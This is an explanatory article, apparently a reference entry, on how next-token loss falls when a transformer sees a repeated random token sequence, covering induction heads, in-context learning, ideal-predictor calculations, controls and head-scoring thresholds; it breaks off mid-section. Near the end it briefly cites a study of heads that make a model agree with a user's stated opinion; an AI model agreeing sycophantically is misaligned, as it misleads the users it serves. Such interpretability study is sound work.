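# Loss curves by token position as evidence of in-context copying in transformer language models

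## Next-token loss, token position and in-context learning

A transformer language model reads text as tokens, mostly words and parts of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. To test whether a model copies from what it has just read, researchers give it a sequence of random tokens and then the same sequence again. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicted each token, stays high throughout the first pass, since nothing in a random sequence indicates what comes next. The loss falls sharply soon after the second pass begins. This fall, the copy drop, helps researchers find and test the parts of a model that copy, especially components called induction heads.

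Neel Nanda ran the test on GPT-2 Small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, in the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*. The notebook is a tutorial for TransformerLens, a software library that exposes a model's internal workings. Nanda drew ten sequences of 50 tokens from a pool of 9,000 tokens, repeated each sequence once, and plotted the average loss by position. Nanda wrote that the model "goes from terrible to very good at the halfway point". Memorized training text cannot explain the improvement, because the pool allows about 10¹⁹⁸ different 50-token sequences and the training data almost certainly contained none of the ten. The model must have used the first copy of each sequence to predict the second.

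### Tokens, vocabulary and loss

A model's tokens come from a fixed list, its vocabulary. GPT-2's has 50,257 entries, and Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a vocabulary of the same size. At every position in a text the model gives each entry a probability of coming next, and the probabilities add up to 1. A researcher who is measuring the model already has the text, and so can look up the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss at that position is

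loss = −ln p

where ln is the natural logarithm. The unit is the nat, and lower is better. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 has a loss of 0. A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 nats, and a probability of 1 in 50,000, roughly what a model would give every token if it spread its bets evenly over the vocabulary, gives 10.8. Even guessing is not the worst possible result. A model that confidently expects English and meets a random token may have given that token much less than 1 in 50,000, and its loss then goes above 10.8. Differences in nats correspond to ratios of probabilities: every fall of 0.69 nats means that the probability of the right token doubled.

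*Induction Heads in Gemma 2B* (2024), a tutorial for another such library, Penzai, repeats the test on a small open model from Google. Tokens picked at random from the whole vocabulary tended to confuse Gemma, so the tutorial uses 20 random digits, each a single token, followed by the same 20 digits. In the first pass, accuracy settled at about 5 to 10%. If those figures are read as probabilities, the loss was 2.3 to 3.0 nats, no better than guessing among ten digits. After the first four digits of the repeat, accuracy rose to about 80 to 100%, or a loss of at most 0.22 nats.

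Ambiguity in the sequence explains part of that short delay. The sequence starts 0, 1, 9, 7, but 0 occurs three times in it, and the pair 0, 1 occurs twice, once before a 9 and once before a 4. Even a perfect copier therefore could not identify which part of the sequence was repeating until the third digit of the repeat.

### The position curve and the training curve

The plot in Nanda's notebook is a position curve. It shows the loss at each token position, averaged over many sequences:

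L(i) = average over sequences of −ln p(token i, given tokens 1 to i − 1)

Losses are averaged across sequences because some tokens are easier to predict than others wherever they occur, and in a single text that variation can hide any effect of position. Ten sequences were enough for Nanda only because copying lowers the loss so much. Averaging can also hide how the loss varies between sequences. An average of 5.4 nats could come from a model that gave every correct token a probability of about 1 in 220, or from one that was certain and correct on half the sequences and gave the correct token a probability of 1 in 50,000 on the other half.

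A position curve plots a model's loss against token position in the text, while the more familiar training curve plots it against training time. The loss on a training curve falls because training improves the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes). The weights stay fixed along a position curve, so if the loss falls, either the model is using the text it has already read to predict better, or the later tokens are inherently easier to predict. When a sequence of 50 random tokens is repeated, the second 50 can't be inherently easier because they are the same tokens as the first 50.

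Kaplan and colleagues plotted loss on web text against position in a 1,024-token context and against training step. Together, the plots show that the model learned to use nearby tokens early in training and more distant tokens only later. Each position curve therefore describes the model at one point in training, and researchers can draw one for every saved checkpoint.

### Layers, heads and the residual stream

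Loss describes only what comes out of a model. To say which part did the copying, one needs a rough picture of the inside, and the one that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field is standard. For each token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector. This vector starts out as a representation of the token itself and then passes through a stack of layers, 12 of them in GPT-2 Small. Every layer contains several attention heads and one block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and each of these components reads the vectors and adds its own output to them. The running total is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector after layer ℓ is

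h(ℓ) = h(0) + everything that the heads and MLPs in layers 1 to ℓ have added

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Because the components add their outputs together, a researcher can remove one attention head's output and see how the predictions change.

In these models, only attention heads move information between positions, so any copying from earlier text has to pass through them. MLPs work on each position separately. At the current token, a head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one, with the weights summing to 1, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current vector. Researchers say that a head attends to a token when it gives that token a large weight. The remaining question is which heads do the copying,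 out of 144 in GPT-2 Small and 1,024 in some models of around 7 billion parameters.

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and raises that token's probability. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends one position back and passes that token's identity forward. One example from TransformerLens is a news article about Michael Jordan. Many surnames can follow "Michael", but once the article has used the full name, an induction head at the next "Michael" attends to the earlier "Jordan" and makes it the likely continuation.

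*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated random sequence. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and its output increases that token's logit. Heads meet these two conditions to varying degrees, but the researchers found a clear group that did so far more than chance would produce. Because researchers identify induction heads on the same kind of input that produces the copy drop, it would be odd if a model with a large copy drop had none. The definition does not establish how much of the drop these heads cause.

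### Two meanings of "in-context learning"

Much of the interest in induction heads comes from a bigger idea, that they explain in-context learning. Unfortunately the phrase has two meanings.

One definition of in-context learning is the fall in loss at later positions in a text. Kaplan and colleagues found that, for a model of a given size, loss fell roughly as a power of the position. Olsson and colleagues adopted this definition and used the difference between the loss at the 50th token and at the 500th as a score. They preferred the definition because it covers everything a model gets from context and does not depend on a choice of tasks, but noted the drawback that it does not isolate any particular behaviour.

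The other, more common meaning of in-context learning is few-shot learning. It comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A few-shot prompt contains some worked examples of a task, such as English sentences with their French translations, and then another English sentence for the model to translate. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in GPT-3's context of 2,048 tokens, and did not change the model's weights. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the largest GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. They deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it had already learned in training.

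The two meanings of in-context learning overlap. A few-shot prompt is a text, and if the examples help, the loss will be lower on later answers than on earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues treated few-shot learning as a close-up view and falling loss as the wide view, and held that the two go together on average. But this correlation can fail in either direction. In the article about Michael Jordan, copying the surname lowers the loss later in the text, although the model has not learned to do any task. In the prompt "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →", a head that finds the previous arrow and copies what followed it will promote "Tokyo". The right answer, Lima, is not in the prompt, so the head cannot copy it.

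Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled either induction heads or function-vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. They then measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks and the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of ordinary text.

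Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads did about as little damage as disabling random heads, provided that the strongest function-vector heads were left in place. In models above 345 million parameters, however, disabling induction heads harmed the loss difference more than disabling function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. A researcher who took only one of these measurements could draw the wrong conclusion about the other, and Yin and Steinhardt think this explains much of the apparent conflict in earlier work. They suggest renaming the loss measure "token-loss difference".

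### Three claims

Discussions of the copy drop often run together three claims that need quite different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the model copies, meaning that it uses the earlier appearance of a sequence to predict the later one. For random tokens, the copy drop nearly proves this by itself, because the weights do not change between the two passes, the model has not seen the sequence in training, and the tokens contain no other pattern to exploit. How much the model copies in ordinary text is less clear, because it has many other ways to predict the next word.

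A loss curve alone cannot establish that induction heads do the copying, since two models with different internal workings could produce the same curve. Testing this requires observing where heads attend and disabling them to see whether the copy drop shrinks. The answer may also vary with the model. The simple pairing of a previous-token head with an induction head comes from transformers with two layers and no MLPs. Barez and colleagues report that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models, where later studies describe induction heads as parts of wider circuits.

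The most ambitious claim is that copying accounts for in-context learning in general. Olsson and colleagues proposed a version of it, that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models, with in-context learning in the sense of falling loss. They called their evidence "preliminary and indirect" and graded it by type of model:

| What induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
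|---|---|---|---|
| Some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence is thus weakest for large models, the ones people actually use, and none of these grades is about few-shot accuracy as such.

The claim also depends on what counts as copying. If copying means reproducing an earlier token exactly, the claim seems very unlikely to hold for few-shot tasks like the one with capital cities. Olsson and colleagues suggested that in large models the same heads also match similar tokens, so a head might find a word's counterpart in another language and raise the probability of a translation of whatever followed it. This looser kind of copying could account for far more of what models do with context. It is also much harder to test with repeated random tokens, because the second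 pass matches the first exactly and a head that can match only identical tokens does as well as one that can also match similar ones.

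## What the loss curve of a copying model should look like

A sequence of random tokens is simple enough that one can calculate the lowest possible loss at every position, both on the first pass and on the repeat. One can also estimate the loss curve of a model that does something cruder than copying. These predictions make it possible to interpret a measured curve.

### The floor on the first pass

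Suppose a researcher draws every token uniformly from a vocabulary of V entries, independently of the others. The model gives each entry x some probability q(x) of coming next. Whatever the model has read so far, each entry really comes next with probability 1/V, so

expected loss = −(1/V) Σ ln q(x) = ln V + (1/V) Σ ln [1 / (V q(x))]

where the sums run over the whole vocabulary. The last term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, here the model's predictions from an even spread. It is never negative. The logarithm curve bends downwards, so the average of ln(V q(x)) cannot exceed the logarithm of the average of V q(x). That average is 1, because the model's probabilities add up to 1, and ln 1 is 0.

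No model can have an average loss below ln V on uniformly random tokens, where V is the vocabulary size, and only a model that assigns every token equal probability reaches this minimum. For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the minimum is 10.82 nats.

A model that favours tokens common in ordinary text has a higher loss on random tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 entries and the model puts 90% of its probability on a tenth of them. Nine times out of ten, the random token falls outside that tenth, where each entry has a probability of about 1 in 450,000. The formula then gives an expected loss of 12.6 nats, which is 1.8 above the floor.

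A gap of that size also appeared in a real, though damaged, model. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 127 million parameters on English, using a vocabulary of about 16,000 tokens, for which the floor is 9.7 nats. They measured its copy loss, the average loss over the repeated part of a random sequence, which was 6.2 nats for the intact model. When they zeroed the output of the first layer's MLP, which the model's copying depends on, the copy loss rose to 11.5 nats, well above the 9.7 that guessing would have given.

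The floor on first-pass loss depends on the token pool. Nanda's test on GPT-2 drew from 9,000 tokens, so a model that knew the pool could have reached a loss of ln 9,000, or 9.1 nats. If the first-pass average falls clearly below the floor, the experiment has a flaw, most likely that the tokens were not drawn uniformly or that some repeated earlier than the researcher intended.

### Why the drop comes one token late

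The sequence consists of 50 random tokens, x₁ to x₅₀, followed by the same 50 in the same order. Nothing in the first 50 tokens indicates that a repeat is about to start, so token 51 is as hard to predict as any token in the first pass. Once token 51 is in the context, the model can match it to the earlier x₁ and predict that x₂ comes next. The copy drop should therefore begin at token 52, the second repeated token.

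If the sequence occurs a third time, this delay disappears. The second pass ends with x₅₀, which x₁ already followed at the end of the first pass, so a copying model can predict the start of the third pass too.

The following calculation, which is original to this reference, shows how far and how fast the loss should fall for an ideal predictor that knows exactly how the sequences are generated. Let V be 50,000. At every position, the sequence has a one-in-a-million chance of starting to copy from each earlier place. Once a copy starts, it continues. Tokens that aren't copied are random.

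- At the first repeated token, the predictor gives x₁ a probability of 1 in 50,000 for turning up by chance plus 1 in 1,000,000 for the start of a copy. The loss is 10.8 nats.
- Then x₁ appears. A copy would produce it for certain, while chance would produce it once in 50,000 times, so the odds that a copy has started rise 50,000-fold, from 1 in a million to 1 to 20. The predictor gives x₂ a probability of about 1 in 21, and the loss is 3.0 nats.
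- Then x₂ appears, and the odds rise by the same factor to 2,500 to 1. The loss on x₃ is 0.0004 nats.

The prior of one in a million is arbitrary, but it affects only the first few tokens. With one in a billion, the losses would be 10.8, 9.6 and 0.3 nats, and then almost zero. The total loss over the repeat is minus the logarithm of the prior, which is 13.8 nats for one in a million and 20.7 for one in a billion. A longer repeat spreads the same total over more tokens. With the one-in-a-million prior, the ideal copy loss is 0.28 nats for a repeat of 50 tokens and 0.11 for one of 128, so copy losses from tests with different lengths are not directly comparable.

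The loss falls more slowly when the tokens are drawn from a small pool. With random digits, as in the test on Gemma 2B, each matching digit raises the odds that the sequence is repeating only tenfold. A predictor that starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 would reach even odds after three matching digits and 10 to 1 after four, which is about when Gemma's accuracy became high. This agreement is weak evidence, because the starting odds could be chosen freely.

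### The induction circuit, step by step

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found induction heads in small models with two attention layers and no MLPs, and worked out how the heads operate from the models' weights. An attention head computes three shorter vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query at the current position with the key at every position up to that point. The resulting scores determine the attention weights, which set how much of each position's value goes into the head's output.

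Fittschen and colleagues trace the circuit on the sequence "a b c a b", which a copier should continue with "c". Once the previous-token head has done its work in an early layer, the five positions hold the following:

| Position | Own token | Token before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | none |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | b |
| 4 | a | c |
| 5 | b | a |

In a later layer, the induction head at position 5 forms its query from the current token, b, and its keys from the right-hand column, which lists the token before each position. Only position 3 has b in that column, so its key matches the query and the head attends there. The value at position 3 comes from that position's own token, c, and the head's output raises the logit of c. This procedure doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it works on random ones. On the first pass there is usually no match, and Elhage and colleagues observed that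 the heads then attend to a special token at the start of the text and do nothing.

The previous-token head has to attend to the position before it whatever the tokens are, so its attention score must depend on distance alone. In the model that Fittschen and colleagues analyzed, the first layer's MLP adds a constant vector at every position, and the previous-token heads' queries and keys come mostly from that constant. The model uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so the score between two otherwise constant vectors depends only on the distance between them. The learned weights make this score peak at a distance of one. When the researchers disabled the two previous-token heads, one induction head's attention to the correct position fell from 70% to 1%.

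They also wrote the circuit by hand into a model whose other weights were random. Before any training, its four induction heads gave 74 to 81% of their attention to the correct position on repeated random tokens. The account is therefore complete enough to reproduce at least the attention pattern.

But the size of the copy drop also depends on how much an induction head raises the right token's logit. Suppose a head attends perfectly and raises that logit by m above the other 50,000 or so, which are all equal. The loss is then about ln(1 + 50,000 e⁻ᵐ), which is 5.8 nats when m = 5 and 0.015 nats when m = 15. Weak output seems to be part of the reason Fittschen and colleagues' intact model had a copy loss of 6.2 nats, even though its induction head put 70% of its attention in the right place. An ideal predictor's loss would have been a small fraction of a nat.

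### Why one attention layer is not enough

The circuit needs two layers because an ordinary head's score for a position depends only on the two vectors it compares, and in the first layer each vector holds a token and perhaps its position, but nothing about its neighbours. At the final b in "a b c a b", for example, a copying head should attend to c, because c followed the earlier b. It should not attend to c in "b a c a b", where a followed the earlier b. But a first-layer head gives c the same score in both sequences, because both have c at position 3 and b at the end. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that the token to copy and the second occurrence of its predecessor "initially have no shared information". An earlier layer therefore has to supply the information that links them.

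This argument does not rule out a single layer that carries a summary of the entire text to the current position and leaves its output stage to pick out the right token. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that, for such a layer to work, the product of the number of heads, the vector length and the number of bits in each number must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. With two layers, the number of heads and the vector length can stay fixed, and only the number of bits has to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of the input length.

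The proof turns the task into a game. Alice holds a list of k bits, Bob holds an index i, and Bob must name Alice's i-th bit after a single message from her. She does not know i, so her message must contain at least k bits. To build the input sequence, Alice writes her bits at every second position. Bob puts a question mark just before bit i and zeros in the remaining positions, and a second question mark ends the sequence. At the end, an induction head outputs the token that followed the first question mark, which is bit i.

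In a one-layer model, each position contributes to a head's sums independently of its neighbours. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of her positions without knowing i and send Bob the totals, which take up about h × m × p bits. Bob adds his share and computes the answer. If the model always answers correctly, those totals must contain all k bits.

The theorem describes how a one-layer model's size must grow with context length, and it does not rule out one-layer copying at the sizes people train. Olsson and colleagues' small models had 12 heads per layer and vectors of length 768. At 16 bits per number, the product of these three figures is about 147,000, well above the context length of 8,192 tokens. Even so, no induction heads formed in their one-layer models until the researchers let each key mix in the key of the previous token. The practical obstacle is probably that training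 does not find the brute-force solution. Sanford and colleagues note that an earlier team also had difficulty training one-layer transformers on the task, while two-layer transformers learned it.

### A second route through position embeddings

Models that store positions differently can reach the same result another way. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector at the start, so heads can move position information around like any other information. Olsson and colleagues reported evidence of a second kind of induction head in GPT-2 that uses this, and called the mechanism "pointer arithmetic".

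On "a b c a b", an early head at position 5 would attend to the previous b, at position 2, and copy that position's embedding forward, so that position 5 holds the location where its token last occurred. The induction head's query would shift this location by one, to position 3, and the head would attend there and copy c. Here the query carries the extra information, rather than the keys as in the ordinary circuit.

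Heads that could perform the first step exist. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) lists several early "duplicate" heads in GPT-2, which attend to earlier occurrences of the current token. One in the first layer gives them 72% of its attention on repeated random sequences. When a first-layer head attends to a given token, its output varies only with the token's position embedding, so the head does pass on the position of the earlier occurrence.

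But GPT-2 also has the usual connection from a previous-token head to an induction head. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) measured how closely the output weights of each earlier head align with the weights that determine where an induction head attends. For all three GPT-2 induction heads it tested, the same previous-token head ranked first out of 60 or 72 candidates. Aligned weights do not prove that the model relies on the connection, and neither result shows how GPT-2 divides the work between the two routes.

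Not every model can use the position route. Rotary embeddings, and the scheme in Elhage and colleagues' models, use position only to compute queries and keys, so heads cannot copy it from one token to another. According to the tutorial *Induction heads—illustrated*, such a model might in principle reconstruct positions and use those, but its author knew of no evidence that any does. The author also thinks that heads using the position route form less easily even where they are possible.

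Both routes match a single token and copy what followed it, so both should produce a high loss on the first repeated token and a low loss from the second onwards. Researchers therefore cannot use any position curve to distinguish them.

### The curves that rival mechanisms predict

Other mechanisms would produce different loss curves. The table gives the lowest loss, in nats, that each could reach on a repeat of 50 different tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. "Near 0" assumes that the mechanism can raise the correct token's logit far above the others.

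| Mechanism | 1st repeated token | 2nd | 3rd | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor, one-in-a-million prior | 10.8 | 3.0 | under 0.001 | near 0 |
| Match one token, copy what followed | 10.8 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Match two tokens, copy what followed | 10.8 | 10.8 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Favour every token already seen | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Copy from 49 positions back | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

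The crudest alternative mechanism raises the probability of every token that has already appeared, regardless of order. Attention heads that do this are common. Elhage and colleagues judged 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model to be copying heads, which attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and make them more likely. On a repeated random sequence, this mechanism can at best spread all the probability evenly over the 50 tokens seen, for a loss of ln 50, or 3.9 nats.

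Even that figure is optimistic, because the head cannot detect when the first pass ends. If it always put half of the probability on tokens already seen, the loss would be 4.6 nats per token in the repeat and 0.7 nats higher on every new token in the first pass. A more sophisticated head could stop favouring each token once it had recurred, but its loss would fall gradually from 3.9 to 0 over the repeat, averaging 3.0, instead of dropping sharply.

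A fixed-offset copier attends a set number of positions back and copies the token there. It does not need to find a matching token, so its loss falls at the first repeated token if the offset fits the repeat length, and does not fall otherwise. A model trained only on repeats of one length could well learn this shortcut, and testing it on other lengths would reveal it.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) introduces a training task that prevents such shortcuts. The item to copy is at a random position, which the model can find only through the correlation between that item's neighbour and the final item. In the paper's experiments, every transformer that solved the task had developed previous-token and induction heads. This circuit is therefore the natural solution when no easier one works, but ordinary training text allows many easier solutions.

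A model that matches longer prefixes starts copying only after two or more tokens in a row agree with an earlier stretch, so its loss drops correspondingly later. Requiring a longer match gains almost nothing on random tokens, since only about 2% of random 50-token sequences from a vocabulary of 50,000 contain any token twice. It matters much more in ordinary text, where the preceding token may have occurred many times with different continuations. However, *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) proves, under a technical assumption, that a two-layer model with one head per layer and no MLPs cannot match prefixes of four or more tokens.

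Real heads can mix these mechanisms. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) tested how much of two induction heads' effect on the loss the simple circuit explains. They used a two-layer model without MLPs, on ordinary web text. They let the real text reach the heads only along the connections that the circuit uses, and fed unrelated text along all the others. If the circuit fully explained the heads' effect, the loss on every token would have stayed the same.

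By that standard, the simple circuit explained 28% of the effect. This rose to 49% when the other first-layer heads could also pass on the tokens involved in the match, and to 55% when the match could cover three recent tokens. The largest remaining errors were on words that had appeared before, and the researchers concluded that one of the heads was also "parroting", or favouring words because they had already occurred. Allowing for that raised the figure to 73.5%. These percentages are for web text, and the simple circuit might do considerably better on random tokens. Still, a head that passes the test for an induction head may also be parroting, and the random-token curve mostly reflects induction.

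A measured curve can therefore rule out some of these rival mechanisms as the whole explanation. A loss well below 3.9 nats through most of a 50-token repeat is too low for a model that only favours tokens it has seen, although a head that does this may still be contributing. A high loss on the first repeated token counts against a fixed offset. The timing of the drop is weaker evidence about prefix length, because a predictor that matches on one token but has a low prior on repetition can produce much the same curve as one that matches on two. With a prior of one in a billion, the ideal predictor's loss on the second repeated token was still 9.6 nats. Even a curve that fits one-token matching perfectly does not show how many heads did the copying.

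## Controlled tests with repeated random tokens

The repeated-random-token test needs only a few lines of code, but researchers choose different tokens, lengths and numbers of copies. These choices affect both the loss and what one can conclude from it.

### Running the test

In its usual form the test has five steps:

1. Draw a block of tokens at random from a chosen pool.
2. Write the model's start-of-sequence token, then the block, then one or more exact copies of the block.
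3. Run the model once over the whole sequence. It reads the true tokens throughout, not its own predictions, so a mistake at one position does not carry over to the next.
4. Work out the loss at every position. The output at position i is a prediction of token i + 1, and comparing it with token i produces a meaningless curve.
5. Do the same with many new blocks and average the results into a position curve.

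Tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary include fragments and symbols that hardly ever appear in the model's training data. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, instead used 100 of the most common English tokens. The choice matters because Niu and colleagues (2025) found that induction heads do worse on rare tokens, though they judged rarity only by a token's index in the vocabulary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extends their test with controlled frequency bands. Each sequence has six tokens, then ten distractors, then the first five tokens again, and the model has to predict the sixth. All 16 distinct tokens come from one band, which allows a clean comparison of common and rare tokens.

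Small pools also cause tokens to repeat within a block. If a researcher draws 50 tokens from a pool of 100, with replacement, about 39% of them will also occur somewhere else in the block. For these tokens, a copier that matches one token has two or more places to copy from. With a pool of 50,000, the figure is about 0.1%. Ji-An and colleagues avoided the problem by shuffling their 100 tokens, so that each occurred once per block.

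The number of sequences needed depends on the measurement. Fittschen and colleagues used 16 blocks of 128 tokens, each repeated once. That is plenty for scoring a head, because the score averages over every position in the repeat, which gives about 2,000 values across the 16 sequences. Each point on the position curve averages only one value per sequence. If the loss at that position has a standard deviation of 2 nats between sequences, 16 sequences give a standard error of 0.5 nats, and reducing the error to 0.1 nats takes 400 sequences.

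Averaging over positions can also mislead. Suppose a model repeats a block of 50 tokens with a loss of 10.8 nats on the first repeated token and 0.1 on each of the other 49. Its copy loss is (49 × 0.1 + 10.8) / 50 = 0.31 nats, three times its loss on the tokens it could copy. For the same model, the average would be 0.53 with a block of 25 tokens and 0.18 with a block of 128. Leaving out the first repeated token fixes this, but plotting the whole curve is better.

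### Why the tokens are random

Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times to see where the heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, would attend. This works for studying attention, but it would be a poor test of loss because the model may have memorized the phrase in training and could predict it without using the earlier copies. Blocks of random tokens rule out such memorization, so a fall in loss on the repeat must come from the first copy, apart from effects that the controls below can catch.

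Random tokens also make copying easier in one respect, because they leave little doubt about where to copy from. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) had frontier models copy strings of lowercase letters, with 50 trials for each length and type of string, and counted only exact copies as correct. The models copied random strings almost perfectly. When a string consisted of long runs of one letter (about 100 letters per run on average) or a single letter throughout, they sometimes wrote far too many letters or stopped too early.

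A model copying a random string can find its place by matching the last few letters, but in the middle of a long run of a's those letters are the same everywhere, so the model can't use them to work out how far it has got. Guo and colleagues also proved that for some ways of encoding position, under limited numerical precision, the model's predictions after a long enough run stay exactly the same however many more a's follow. A model that does well on random tokens may therefore still copy other text unreliably. The standard test also doesn't require the model to stop at the right point, because the researcher supplies the repeat.

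### Controls

The simplest control replaces the second copy with a new random block from the same pool. This keeps the positions and the kind of token the same but leaves nothing to copy. If the loss still falls, the model is responding to position or adapting to the pool of tokens. Such adaptation is plausible with restricted pools, since a model that has just processed 50 common English words may assign higher probability to other common words. Copying therefore explains only the difference between the repeated and control curves in the second block, rather than the full drop in loss between the two halves of the repeated sequence.

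Shuffling the second copy keeps its tokens but changes their order. A model that only favours tokens it has already seen will do equally well on a shuffled copy and an exact one. A model that copies in order may do worse on the shuffled copy than on new tokens, because it confidently predicts the wrong token. If it gives 99% probability to the token that came next in the first copy and spreads the rest evenly over 50,000 tokens, its loss when that prediction is wrong is 15.4 nats, compared with 10.8 for a uniform guess.

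Saanum and Schulz applied this control to attention by scrambling the third of their seven copies. Two of the heads they studied almost stopped attending to that copy. The scrambled copy still contained the current token, so a head that matched only that token would still have attended there. These heads must also have been using the tokens before the current one.

Varying the block length or putting a random number of other tokens between the copies rules out copying from a fixed number of positions back. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) puts a separator token between two copies of a 500-token block. The separator changes the expected loss curve, because a model that has learned that it signals a repeat can predict even the first repeated token.

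More copies of the sequence help to show why the loss is still high in the second copy. Suppose it is 3 nats there. If it drops to 0.1 in the third copy, the model could already copy but had assigned too low a probability to the sequence repeating. If it stays at 3, it is more likely that the heads find the right token but do not raise its logit enough.

### Scoring individual heads

The same sequences help to find induction heads, because the researcher knows in advance which token such a head should attend to. Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common, and repeated them four times after a start token. A head's prefix-matching score was its average attention, over ten such sequences, from each token to the tokens that followed that token's earlier occurrences. Read literally, their appendix describes the tokens that preceded the earlier occurrences,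 but that contradicts their own definition of an induction head, and later studies use the token that followed. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) applies the same method, with blocks of 50 tokens, to a model whose vocabulary includes units of recorded speech.

A head may attend to the right token without copying it, so Olsson and colleagues also gave each head a copying score. They ran the model on 25 random tokens without repeats, converted the head's output directly into logits, subtracted the mean and discarded the negative values. They then divided the increase for the attended token by the total increase for all tokens in the sample, and rescaled the ratio to run from −1, for a head that raises only other tokens' logits, to 1, for a head that raises only the attended token's logit.

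Olsson and colleagues left the start token out of this second test by mistake. Without it, induction heads that find no match have to attend to something else. They warned that, as a result, some heads that match prefixes on real text get anomalously low scores on this test.

Ji-An and colleagues computed their copying score from the model's weights, without a test sequence. They multiplied the weight matrices that lead from an input token, through the head, to the output logits, then divided the sum of the product's eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. Mostly positive eigenvalues indicate that the head tends to raise the logit of whatever token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues' copying score agreed well with this measure in small models without MLPs.

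Researchers have to choose how high a head must score to count as an induction head, and a common threshold is a prefix-matching score above 0.3. Fittschen and colleagues, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), and Godey and Artzi's *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) all use it. In Fittschen and colleagues' test, attention spread evenly across tokens would score about 0.008 and an untrained model scored about 0.006, so a head is unlikely to pass 0.3 by chance. But the exact cutoff is arbitrary, and a head that scores 0.29 hardly differs from one that scores just above 0.3.

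The threshold also depends on the formula. With one repeat, a perfect head scores 1 on Fittschen and colleagues' measure. With four copies, a token in the last copy has three earlier successors to attend to, and its attention weights on them can sum to at most 1. Averaging over all such individual weights, as Olsson and colleagues' description suggests, gives a perfect head a score of only 0.5. Ji-An and colleagues divide the attention on correct targets by all of the head's attention. They give the maximum as 1, but the first copy has no correct targets, so a perfect head would score about 0.5 if the sum covers the whole prompt.

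Relative thresholds have a different weakness. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines heads that help a model agree with a user's stated opinion, and checks whether they are merely induction heads. It counts a head as an induction head if its prefix-matching score, averaged over 30 sequences, and its copying score are both above the 95th percentile. In a model with 1,024 heads, about 51 exceed each cutoff, however low the scores are. If the two scores were unrelated, two or three heads would pass both cutoffs, even in a model that could not copy at all.

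Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, selected heads whose attention peaked at the correct token, compared with positions up to ten tokens on either side. They set no minimum score. Four heads in an untrained GPT-2 Small met this criterion, but with 144 heads and 21 positions, we would expect about seven to do so by chance.

Some published scores are hard to interpret. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) reports mean induction scores of 0.26 to 0.54 for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on blocks of 1,000 tokens repeated once. By its formula, the average head in the highest-scoring model would place more than half its attention on a single token out of a thousand or more. Godey and Artzi found only 13 to 15 heads above 0.3 in ordinary models with 768 heads, and on much shorter sequences.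 The higher scores probably reflect a difference in calculation, so they shouldn't be compared with scores from other studies.

### Copying from further back

Godey and Artzi also measured how copying changes with distance. They trained ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, as a baseline for models with a built-in copy head. They then gave each model random blocks of various lengths, repeated once, and measured the average loss on the second copy.

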